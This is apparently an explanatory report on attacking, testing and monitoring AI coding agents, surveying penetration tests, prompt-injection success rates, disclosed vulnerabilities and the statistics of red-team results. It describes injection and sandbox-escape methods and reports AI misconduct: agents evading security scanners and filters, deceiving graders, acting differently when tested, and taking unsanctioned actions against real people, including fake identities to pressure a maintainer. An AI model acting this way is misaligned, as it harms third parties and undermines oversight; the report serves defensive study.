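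One response is to let the user overrule the block, as OpenAI's July monitor does. But users who have seen many false alarms may continue without looking, just as developers learn to click through permission prompts. Another response is to block only a few kinds of action, where a mistake would do serious harm and legitimate use is rare, and to review everything else afterwards. In the failing-test job, a company could block any upload to an unknown host but let the agent edit a test and have the monitor review the edit later. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is similarly selective. A presumption in favour of pausing would be unworkable if it applied to every alert, but only the most severe alerts page anyone.

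### The model's reasoning as evidence

OpenAI's monitor also reads the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it acts. A list of actions might show that the agent deleted a failing test and then opened a pull request. The reasoning could show whether the agent thought the test was an outdated duplicate or deleted it to make the suite pass. These cases need different responses because the first is an honest mistake that review should catch, while the second suggests the agent will do it again.

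The reasoning can also show whose instruction the agent followed, which the default telemetry doesn't. If the agent uploads a file because of hidden text in the customer's issue, the investigator may find the issue mentioned in the reasoning and trace the upload to the customer.

OpenAI says in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Two of its cases from 2026 fit that claim. The long-running model that OpenAI paused wrote openly that it was working around a security scanner, and the models in the Hugging Face tests were explicit about trying to deceive the program that graded them. But OpenAI found these cases partly by searching the reasoning, so it would be less likely to find sessions in which the model wrote nothing revealing.

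Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere also worry that larger models, or changes in training methods or data, could make the reasoning less informative. OpenAI describes the model's training as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This finding was based largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors.

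The model writes its own chain of thought, so the text can be false from the start, just as a log entry can. A hash chain can prove only that nobody changed it afterwards. A signed connection record created outside the sandbox doesn't depend on the model's account. If the chain of thought mentions only a package download but the record shows a connection to an unknown host, the investigator should believe the record.

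Most companies that use coding agents can't make this comparison themselves. Claude Code's customers, for example, can export the actions but not the full reasoning. OpenAI's customers benefit from the monitoring of GPT-6 Astra but depend on OpenAI to run the monitoring and act on the alerts. The records customers control come mostly from the sandbox's exits, the operating system and the services the agent contacts, so those are the records they most need to protect from the agent and have someone read.

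## What have penetration tests of coding agents found?

Before a test, the testers and the company agree on what the testers may attack and what access they start with. For the agent in the failing-test job, the testers might start with the same access as the customer who filed the issue, who can read the public code and write comments but can't change the code. The testers and the company also choose targets, such as getting a harmful change into the billing library, stealing a key or taking over the machine that runs the agent.

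The testers then have to prove that an attack worked. An agent may claim to have sent a file when it hasn't, so they look for an effect outside the model, such as a test file arriving on their own server. They then report the flaw privately to whoever can fix it, and normally allow time for a fix before publishing.

Some attacks target the model and others target the software around it. Instructions hidden in an issue target the model, and they work only if the model follows them. Attacks that exploit a gap in a command filter, or a container with access to internal storage, target the harness or the hosting. Attackers often combine the two kinds, because hidden text can get the agent to act, and weaknesses in the harness or host determine how much harm the action does.

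### IBM's test of a GitHub issue assistant

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, May 2026) reports tests that IBM Research carried out in 2025 on two unnamed proprietary products. Most earlier research had covered open-source agents, and the team wanted to know whether stricter coding standards and formal reviews lead to safer agents.

One of the products is an assistant that helps developers deal with GitHub issues. When a developer adds a tag to an issue, the assistant copies the repository and sends the issue's text and comments to one or more agents, which look for the faulty code and suggest a fix. A judging step picks the best suggestion, and the assistant posts it as a comment. If the developer adds an editing tag, more agents write the code change, and the assistant posts the chosen version as a comment or a pull request.

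The testers considered two kinds of attacker. A "contributor", like the customer in the failing-test job, can read the code and open issues but can't change the repository. An "owner" can also change code and tag issues. The testers attacked a copy of the assistant that ran separately from the live service. They had the assistant's source code and a diagram of its infrastructure, but they say this only saved time, since a determined outsider could have learned much the same by using the assistant.

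A contributor could corrupt the assistant's proposed fixes. The assistant compared the error messages in an issue with the code, and when they didn't match, it often relied on the issue. An attacker could therefore report an invented error and tell the assistant to change its own copy of the code until the error looked real. The original repository stayed the same, but the assistant based its fix on the altered copy. In the failing-test job, a customer could use this method to make the assistant propose changes to correct code, and the pull request would look like a fix for a genuine bug.

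The assistant also gave detailed replies when an attack failed. It was open to the public, so attackers could practise on their own repositories until they found text that worked.

Both kinds of attacker could then take over the container that hosted the assistant. The developers had limited the assistant to shell commands that agents often used in benchmark tests, and had left out those they considered dangerous. But two of the permitted commands had little-known features that could start other programs, so a malicious issue could lead the assistant to run any code the attacker wanted.

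The testers used this to open a reverse shell, a connection from the container to an outside server that let them run commands in the container. From there they could reach internal resources, including cloud storage with copies of the repositories that used the assistant. Someone who could only file an issue in one project could therefore access other projects' code once a developer tagged the issue.

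### IBM's test of an agent-building platform

The other product lets customers build chatbot agents from ready-made tools and publish them. The testers assumed the attacker was an ordinary customer and looked for ways to get more access than the platform was supposed to give. They left out customers publishing harmful agents on purpose, which was possible but wouldn't be a flaw in the platform.

Two of the tools, a Python interpreter and a builder for custom tools, could run code on the platform's servers. The developers had set few restrictions because they thought of the product as a playground and expected customers to add safeguards before serious use. When the testers asked for code that would open a reverse shell, the model identified it as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. The tool builder's debugging interface ran the customer's code directly, without involving the model,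 so the model's safety training made no difference there.

Inside the container, the testers found no limits on outgoing connections and few on requests to the kernel. The container also held certificates and the addresses of internal services. Some files remained in storage between containers, so one customer might have been able to read what another had left.

Two tests are too few to show how common these flaws are. The GitHub assistant used open-source models from 2025, and a newer model might follow fewer of the hidden instructions. But even with a better model, the debugging interface would still have been open and the container's network unrestricted.

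### What the developers had relied on

After the tests, IBM asked the developers what safeguards they had put in place beforehand. The GitHub assistant's team said that a user who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But GitHub's formatting lets an author hide text from the displayed page while leaving it in the raw text, which the assistant reads, so a user could read the whole displayed issue, tag it and never see the instructions that the agent would follow.

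The team had also relied on lists of permitted and forbidden commands. The filter compared each command with fixed patterns and skipped the forbidden list if the command matched the permitted one. Besides using the little-known features, the testers could therefore attach a forbidden command to a permitted one. Such lists cover only the uses their creators thought of, and an agent can write a new command every time.

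Finally, the developers had trusted their existing cloud set-up, which already hosted other applications and had monitoring for unusual behaviour. The monitoring didn't flag the attacks because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address. Eykholt and colleagues compare such an agent to an insider whom an outsider can control. They add that the systems didn't always log the agent's reasoning, actions and results, and that these logs would have helped to detect and investigate attacks.

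### IBM's review of OpenClaw

To see whether agents had become safer since 2025, the team reviewed the defences in OpenClaw's code and design as of February 2026, but didn't run a full penetration test. Companies often base their own agents on open-source projects like OpenClaw.

OpenClaw restricts who can address it in a group chat, can run its tools in containers, and scans add-on skills for malware. But its main session runs outside any sandbox by default, usually with all of the user's privileges. In theory, hidden text could make the agent change its own settings or code and switch off its defences. The team thinks no patch can remove this danger, because it follows from letting an agent act as the user.

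OpenClaw's permission rules are also hard to use because they apply to the whole system, an agent, a session or a tool, and it is hard to work out which rule takes priority. A user can easily write a valid rule that permits more than they meant, and an automatic audit may miss the mistake because it can't determine what the user intended.

IBM recommends four controls for any agent:

- a sandbox with limited privileges and network access
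- access rules for each tool that depend on context, such as who made the request and who owns the repository
- checks on the agent's inputs and outputs, including a search for hidden text
- logs of the agent's own activity, as well as of the machine it runs on

If the GitHub assistant's storage had enforced a context rule, an attacker who took over the container could have reached only the repository with the tagged issue. The team doubts that most developers know enough to build all the necessary protections, so it asks researchers to supply ready-made sandboxes that developers can add with a simple call.

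### AIShellJack: how often hidden instructions worked in 2025

IBM's tests show what experts could do to two products but don't give a success rate for attacks. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured that rate for two coding editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

The test program AIShellJack contains 314 payloads, each a request for a coding agent to take a harmful action. They cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers have used. The researchers took the actions from a library that companies use to test whether their security software detects attacks, and reworded any description that sounded openly hostile. They hid each payload in a rules file, a set of coding guidelines that developers often download from the internet and that the agent treats as instructions.

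For each test, the program opened a real project in the editor and asked the agent to reorganise the code according to the rules file. It then recorded the agent's commands for up to three minutes. The researchers had set both editors to run commands without asking for approval.

A test counted as a success if the agent ran a command that matched the payload's purpose, even if the command didn't have its full effect. The program that checked for matches could accept just a fifth of the expected command. But two of the researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found that the program had classified 99.1% of them correctly. They also found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole harmful action.

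The success rates for the five combinations of editor and model, all on the same TypeScript project, were:

| Editor and model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Cursor, model chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% or 73.9% |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The paper gives both figures for Cursor with Gemini. The lower one is probably right, because it and the failures listed beside it add up to about 100%. With either figure, Gemini carried out far more of the attacks in Cursor than in Copilot, so the results depended on the editor as well as the model.

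The researchers also broke down the results by the attacker's goal, using Cursor's automatic mode on five projects:

| Attacker's goal | Payloads | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Get into a system | 3 | 93.3% |
| Learn about the machine and network | 56 | 91.1% |
| Do damage | 20 | 83.0% |
| Control the machine remotely | 17 | 80.0% |
| Gather data | 20 | 77.0% |
| Run malicious code | 30 | 75.3% |
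| Gain higher privileges | 38 | 71.5% |
| Steal credentials | 39 | 68.2% |
| Avoid detection | 113 | 67.6% |
| Keep access for later | 37 | 62.7% |
| Send data out | 9 | 55.6% |

The payload counts add up to more than 314, so some payloads must serve several goals. The top and bottom rows are based on very few payloads. The rate for learning about the machine may be high because those commands look ordinary. Agents often list files or check settings in harmless work.

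In a smaller comparison with 20 payloads, changing the developer's request made little difference, but changing the attacker's wording mattered much more. The standard hidden text worked 15 times out of 20, while one plainer version worked once and another never worked.

Liu and colleagues also told the agent to write the harmful commands into a program file instead of running them in the terminal. In 277 of 314 tests on one project, the file contained what the attacker wanted. Blocking only the agent's terminal commands wouldn't stop this attack, because the developer might later run the program as part of normal work.

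These figures come from one run of each test on Cursor 1.2.2 and on Copilot in Visual Studio Code 1.102, with models from the first half of 2025. Vendors have changed both products since, so the percentages don't show the current risk. The set-up favoured the attacker, because nobody had to approve the agent's commands and an agent is supposed to follow a rules file. It should give less authority to a customer's comment on an issue. But the payloads used plain language, and a skilled attacker would probably disguise them better.

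### A review of 78 studies

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, January 2026) reviews 78 studies of such attacks and classifies each attack by how it arrives, what form it takes and whether it spreads. For example, a malicious instruction can arrive in a repository, on a web page or in the description of an outside tool. It may act once, change the agent's settings to stay in effect, or copy itself into other projects.

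One of their cases shows how an attack can have lasting effects. Text in a GitHub issue could lead Copilot to edit its own settings so that later actions no longer needed approval. Copilot could write to its own configuration by default, and nobody had treated the approval setting as sensitive. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025.

The review's main claim is that attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against the best defences if the attacker adapts to them. Its clearest evidence comes from six tools that detect injected instructions. Their reported bypass rates were all below 12%, but rose to between 78% and 93% when other researchers adapted their attacks to each tool.

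The review's list of attack types is more useful than its numbers. Maloyan and Namiot took the success rates from other studies and didn't repeat the tests. They count 42 attack techniques in one place and 31 in another, and give the number of defences as both 18 and 12. Elsewhere, they describe the 85% figure as the share of attacks that work against at least one product, which is a much weaker claim.

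The review also misreports the AIShellJack results. It lists sending data out as the most successful goal, at 84%, and keeping access as the least successful, at 41%. Liu and colleagues measured 55.6% for sending data out and 62.7% for keeping access. Their success rates ranged from 41% to 84% across products and projects, not across goals.

Maloyan and Namiot rate Claude Code's overall vulnerability as low and Cursor's as critical. The low rating depends partly on their claim that Claude Code always asks for confirmation, but one of its modes skips the prompts. Later in 2026, a researcher found serious flaws in Claude Code's automated use.

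### The Black Hat findings of 2026

Elad Meged of Novee Security, which sells AI penetration testing, presented his attacks on Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. He had tested the agents, with their default settings, in the vendors' own GitHub repositories, where an agent can start work as soon as someone files an issue or a pull request, and nobody checks each step. A single malicious issue could be enough for an attack, according to *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026).

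Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports three flaws in Claude Code and one each in Google's and OpenAI's coding agents. One of the Claude Code flaws could let hidden text in a GitHub issue make the agent run an attacker's code on the runner for the repository's automated jobs. According to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*, this could expose API keys and allow changes to the repository.

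A later flaw let an attacker steal data through Hugging Face. The whole site was approved in advance for Claude Code's web-fetching tool, including pages that anyone can create, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026). A misled agent could encode a secret in its requests to an attacker's page on the site. Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* adds that the attacker could read the secret from the site's public download counts. Anthropic fixed the flaw and published an advisory in June.

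The official record rates this flaw's severity as medium (6.0 out of 10). Underhill lists the same record number beside the code-execution attack, but the record covers only the data theft.

Anthropic paid Meged a bounty in each round and fixed what he reported. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he says the fixes were sound, but he learned from each one where the new boundary was and so where to look next. He thinks paying for one bug at a time can make a vendor treat a shared weakness as separate, closed cases.

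Google's flaw received the maximum severity, 10.0. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a copy of Google's advisory, describes two causes:

- When Gemini CLI ran without a user present, it automatically trusted the settings in the project folder. A malicious pull request could include settings that ran code.
- In a mode that approves every action, Gemini CLI ignored the operator's list of permitted commands. Hidden text could then make the agent run a command that the operator had never allowed.

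The settings flaw didn't require the model to do anything. Novee (2026) says such settings can take effect before the sandbox starts. Google fixed both causes in April 2026. Gemini CLI now applies the command list in every mode, and users must explicitly configure unattended jobs to trust a folder. Google warned that some customers' existing jobs would stop loading their settings until someone updated the jobs.

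An attacker could get Codex to change a file of standing instructions because the sandbox's rules did not protect it. In a job with several stages, a later stage would then treat the attacker's text as trusted. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as untrusted input.

Mynavi News reports that the vendors had fixed all the flaws before Novee published them, but Underhill says customers whose Codex jobs share files between stages may still be exposed. Both can be right, since OpenAI's change to its own repository doesn't affect how customers set up theirs.

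Meged argues that hidden text only delivered his attacks and that the real flaws were in the harness. For example, a harness may approve a command because it only reads data, and a later step may post the output on a public page. Each decision looks reasonable alone, but together they leak a secret. He recommends rechecking whether data can be trusted just before something uses it, and tracing what happens to everything the agent can influence. Novee has a commercial interest in this view, but the Gemini CLI settings flaw supports it.

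### Contests and newer attacks

Pwn2Own is a contest that pays researchers for previously unknown attacks on widely used products. In May 2026, its Berlin event included a category for coding agents. On the first day, contestants demonstrated 24 new flaws across all categories and won $523,000 (Childs, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, 2026). On the second day, Le Duc Anh Vu of Viettel Cyber Security won $30,000 for an attack on Cursor. Another contestant's attack on Claude Desktop worked on stage but relied on a known bug (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Day Two Results*, 2026).

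Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) attributes the weaknesses in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor to overly powerful developer tools beneath the agents and to misplaced trust between agents and users. A successful entry in the contest, which Trend Micro organises, is good evidence that an attack works on a current product, but it doesn't show how many attempts failed first. Every team used language models in its work, so these models may also make such flaws quicker to find.

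In July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute published an attack on newer models. It worked on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5. The victim only had to ask the agent to check someone else's open-source code for security problems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, files in that code presented a harmful program as part of the project's normal checks. In modes that let the agent run commands without asking if they are judged safe, it ran the program on the victim's machine.

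This proof of concept shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed. Still, it involved models about a year newer than those in AIShellJack, and the attacker again relied on text that made a harmful step look routine.

### Old faults and untrusted text

In September 2026, a security company called AIR found a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI handled plugins, which add functions to an agent. A developer can pin a plugin to a version that someone has reviewed, so that its author can't change it unnoticed. All four agents requested the pinned version but didn't check that they had received it, so an attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could substitute other code.

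Automatic updates, the default in Claude Code and Codex, could bring the substitute to plugins that people had already installed. The attack on three of the four agents needs a type of branch name that GitHub doesn't allow, though some other code hosts do. AIR told the vendors in June. Anthropic and OpenAI released fixes, but Microsoft had not by mid-September, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). Google had retired Gemini CLI instead of fixing it, so existing copies will keep the flaw.

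The other finding involves configuration that makes Git run a program, a problem on Commey's list. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports eight such flaws in seven coding agents, four of them still unpatched at publication.

The table separates the attacks that need the model to follow an attacker's text from those that don't:

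| Finding | Must the model follow the attacker's text? | Ordinary fault involved |
|---|---|---|
| False error reports to the GitHub assistant | Yes | None needed |
| Takeover of the GitHub assistant's container | Yes | Weak command filter, poor isolation |
| Takeover through the agent platform's debugging interface | No | Unrestricted code, poor isolation |
| AIShellJack | Yes | None needed, with approvals off |
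| Data theft from Claude Code through Hugging Face | Yes | Approval of a whole website |
| Gemini CLI's trust in project settings | No | Automatic trust in a file |
| Gemini CLI's ignored command list | Yes | A rule the program didn't enforce |
| Codex's standing instructions | Yes | Incomplete file protection |
| AI Now's attack on security reviews | Yes | None needed, with automatic approval on |
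| Plugin pinning | No | Missing check on a version |

Most of these findings include an ordinary software flaw, which fits IBM's view that many flaws in agents repeat old ones. But most of the attacks also needed an agent that would follow instructions in a stranger's text. A conventional program with the same command filter would have been much harder to attack through a bug report, because it wouldn't turn the report's text into commands.

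The two kinds of weakness need different remedies. Google could make Gemini CLI enforce the command list, and a tester can repeat the attack to confirm that it now fails. Maloyan and Namiot compare hidden instructions to a database problem that developers largely solved by sending commands and data separately, but nobody has found an equivalent fix for language models. A vendor can train a model to ignore more hidden instructions, but a reworded attack may still succeed after the original stops working.

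## What does a passed penetration test show?

Suppose testers plant hidden instructions in the customer's issue 300 times, and the agent in the failing-test job ignores them every time. Ordinary software normally does the same thing when it gets the same input in the same state, so an attack that fails once will normally keep failing until something changes. But a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same issue can lead to a different session each time. Attackers will also try wording the testers didn't think of, and the company may change the model, harness, tools or instructions a week after the test.

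### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose each of the 300 attacks has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. The probability that all 300 fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the true success rate were higher than 1%, this result would be even less likely. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the success rate. For n failed attacks, the bound is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is close to 3/n.

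A 1% success rate is still high if attackers can keep trying. The probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Clean attempts in the test | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

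The true rate could be far below the bound, or zero. But a company that expects 100 hostile issues and wants good evidence that all of them will fail needs tens of thousands of test attacks without a single success.

### Where independence fails

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of the 8,000 attempts succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, Shade would have broken about 27 of the scenarios at least once. It broke 13, because the successes were concentrated in the weaker scenarios, and all 200 attempts failed in each of the others.

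A tester who happens to pick a scenario in which the agent resists attack could see 200 attempts fail and learn nothing about the scenarios in which it is vulnerable. Similarly, 300 failed attacks through one customer issue are little evidence of whether an attack through a package's documentation would fail.

Clustering also means that repeated attempts can help an attacker less than the formula predicts. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against the older Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

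### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test replays attacks written in advance. In an adaptive test, the attacker changes the attack after seeing how the agent responded. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two on agents that use web pages. They started from hidden instructions, most of which attackers had placed on real websites, and gave each of seven agents 1,024 tasks in a sandbox.

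On each task, the program first tried the original text. If the attack failed, one model analyzed the agent's run for the cause, and another rewrote the text. The program then reset the sandbox and tried again, up to 64 attempts in all. A separate check of the agent's answer and any changes in the sandbox determined whether the attack had worked.

| Model behind the agent | Original text | After adaptation | After adaptation, when the attack had to change something |
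|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The fixed test would have ranked GPT-5.5 safest of the seven and Sonnet 5 no better than average, but Sonnet 5 resisted the adaptive attacker best. The last column is probably the most relevant to coding agents, whose worst mistakes are actions such as pushing code. Part of the increase may come from repetition alone, because the original text got one attempt and the adaptive attacker got up to 64.

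In a separate test, Chen and colleagues also asked the models whether each page contained an attack. In 74% of the cases where a model had followed a hidden instruction, it flagged the same page as an attack when asked. A company therefore can't assume that an agent with a good detection score will ignore the attacks it detects.

Anthropic calls its own adaptive tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up and are more likely to be noticed with each failed attempt. That is fair for a private system, but attackers can practise on their own copy of a popular coding agent, as they could with the GitHub assistant that IBM tested.

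### The attacker's skill

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested how much the result of an adaptive attack depends on the attacker. Their attacker was 16 copies of a model, which worked in pairs, shared notes and could see the best attempts so far. The copies tried to make the target call a tool unrelated to the user's request, with up to 320 attempts on each of 100 scenarios.

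Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, resisted every attack in 100 scenarios when the attacker was Gemini 3.6 Flash and had 150 attempts per scenario. All 15,000 attempts failed, so the formula would put the upper bound at 0.02%. When Argon was the attacker, it broke 13 of the scenarios within 150 attempts and 34 within 320. The 0.02% bound therefore applied only to attackers no stronger than Gemini 3.6 Flash.

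Argon was also a much better attacker when it could learn from its successes. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, it failed in 34 scenarios with a fixed list of strategies, but in only five when it could add each success to the list. This is another reason the results of different scenarios may not be independent, because a success in one makes a success in the next more likely.

Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences Google runs outside the model, and the attack goals were harmless in themselves, so the figures don't measure the risk of a real theft. But they suggest that a passed test goes out of date as attackers get better models, even if nobody changes the agent.

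An agent can also pass an adaptive test because the attack program is broken. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, describes trying such a test with another team's attack program. Against most of the models and defences, the program never scored a point, so its scores could not distinguish better attempts from worse ones. The researchers did not treat this as evidence of resistance to adaptive attacks, and claimed resistance only to fixed ones. Testers can guard against this by first running the attack program on an agent with known weaknesses.

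Some researchers report the attacker's effort as well as the success rate. In *SecPO* (2026), new training for a model raised the average number of attempts per successful attack from 109 to 227 and the average cost from $5.92 to $34.90. A company can compare the cost of an attack with the value of what it protects, such as a cloud key that could easily be worth more than $35 if stolen.

### Tests of the agent's own conduct

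All these tests, like IBM's tests and AIShellJack, involve an attacker. They don't show what the agent does when nobody is trying to mislead it, such as whether it would delete a failing test to finish the job. A test of conduct gives the agent a task, an obstacle and perhaps an opportunity to break a rule, and records what it does.

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents hacking challenges on simulated company networks. The test was meant to measure skill, but it also showed how the agents behaved. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

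| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

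The test conditions were unusual in several ways:

- AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools.
- It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.
- It didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone.
- In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents with correct instructions also overstepped.

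The rate of about 8% (10 of 122 runs) is not an estimate of how often a coding agent would attack strangers in normal use, because companies can't buy the models in this configuration and few developers ask an agent to break into a network. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so they weren't 19 separate lapses. The runs also weren't fully independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

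The clean runs also prove little. Even if the five other models were treated as one, their 44 clean runs would leave an upper bound of about 7% on the rate of such behaviour. The incident does show that the behaviour is possible without an attacker or an instruction to deceive. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely it is elsewhere.

Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's use of Opus 5 is closer to ordinary work. In fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic checked, the model tried to get around a safety filter or network restriction. In one case, a filter wrongly blocked an early version's pull request, and the model ran its own copy of the filter to find out what had triggered it. The 0.01% figure can't be compared with AISI's 8%, because one run contains many responses. Anthropic's conduct tests also focus on the model rather than on products such as Claude Code, so they may miss problems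 that come from the harness.

### When the agent recognises a test

Conduct tests rely on the agent behaving the same way in real work, but models can sometimes tell the difference. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, mentioned being in a test "significantly" more often than earlier models. Opus 5 mentioned it less often, and Anthropic doesn't know why. A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have noticed. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so.

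If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, passing the test will overstate how well it behaves in real use. AISI gave several Claude models the beginning of an act of sabotage to see whether they would continue it. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.6 3% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advises caution about such results, partly because models increasingly recognise tests.

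The opposite mistake, taking real people for part of a test, may be more dangerous because the agent may treat them as fair targets. In the July incident, Mythos 5 wrote that GitHub was probably real but apparently still decided that the developers it was targeting were part of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulation to study this. The model often concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in models from other companies and recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

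Testers can cause a model to confuse real systems with simulated ones. Anthropic reports that Claude models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests in which the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access.

### How this compares with tests on staff

For employees, the closest equivalent to a test of resistance is a phishing exercise, in which a company sends its own staff a fake malicious email and counts how many click the link. Tests of conduct are rarer. A company might leave a tempting but worthless file within reach and see who opens it, but it can't ethically put an employee under severe pressure to see whether they will commit fraud. Researchers can test agents this way. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which models sabotaged code or assisted fraud.

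A company also can't test the same employee thousands of times, because the employee would remember the first test email and later results would partly measure that memory. An agent can start each session with no memory of the last one, so testers can repeat exactly the same situation, then change one word and repeat it again. They can collect 12,000 results in a day.

If 5% of staff click the link in a phishing test, one of the other 95% may warn the security team. But when an attack works on an agent 5% of the time, every copy of that agent has the same weakness, and the attacker can send the same text to every company that uses it. Using several models may help less than it seems. Chen and colleagues' attacker succeeded against all seven agents on 28% of the tasks, although it adapted its text to each agent. One successful fix does protect every copy, whereas a company has to train its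 employees one by one.

### What retesting on each change would require

A company first needs to know exactly what it tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards, so a result for one may not hold for the other. Besides the model's name, the company should record the versions of the harness and plugins, the permission settings, the available tools and the standing instructions.

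Changes that look minor can have large effects, and not always in the expected direction. In Anthropic's tests without extra safeguards:

| Change | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|
| From Sonnet 5 to the newer Opus 5, coding | 7 of 40 scenarios broken | 13 of 40 |
| Extended thinking turned off in Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% of attempts succeed | 17.44% |
| Extended thinking turned off in Opus 4.8, browsing | 31.5% of attempts succeed | 17.8% |

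A passed test may also no longer apply once an agent gets new tools. VentureBeat reports that attackers failed in all 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. A coding agent that passes a test with only a shell would need another test before the company gives it a browser.

After each change, the company would have to do four things:

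1. Repeat every attack that has ever worked, to check that old weaknesses haven't returned.
2. Run a new adaptive attack with the strongest attacker available, spread over many scenarios.
3. Repeat the conduct tests in the harness that developers actually use.
4. Compare the results with a limit that the company set beforehand, and hold back the change if they exceed it.

The second step needs the most computing. To rule out a 1% attack success rate in each of 40 scenarios, testers need about 300 attempts in each with no successes, or 12,000 sessions in total. At three minutes a session, that takes 600 hours, or six hours with 100 copies of the agent running at once. A smaller test would miss a gradual decline in security. If an update doubled the success rate from 0.5% to 1%, the expected number of successes in 300 attempts would rise from 1.5 to 3, which could easily be chance. In 12,000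 attempts, it would rise from 60 to 120.

A vendor can do this for each new model. OpenAI, for example, trained the automated attacker described in *GPT-Red* (2026) and used it to make GPT-5.6 more robust. But a model trained against one attacker may still be vulnerable to others. Using attacks that people had written in a contest, Anthropic measured a 20.0% success rate within 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, barely below the 20.8% against GPT-5.5. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so an independent team should repeat the comparison. A retest should also use a different attacker from the one used in training.

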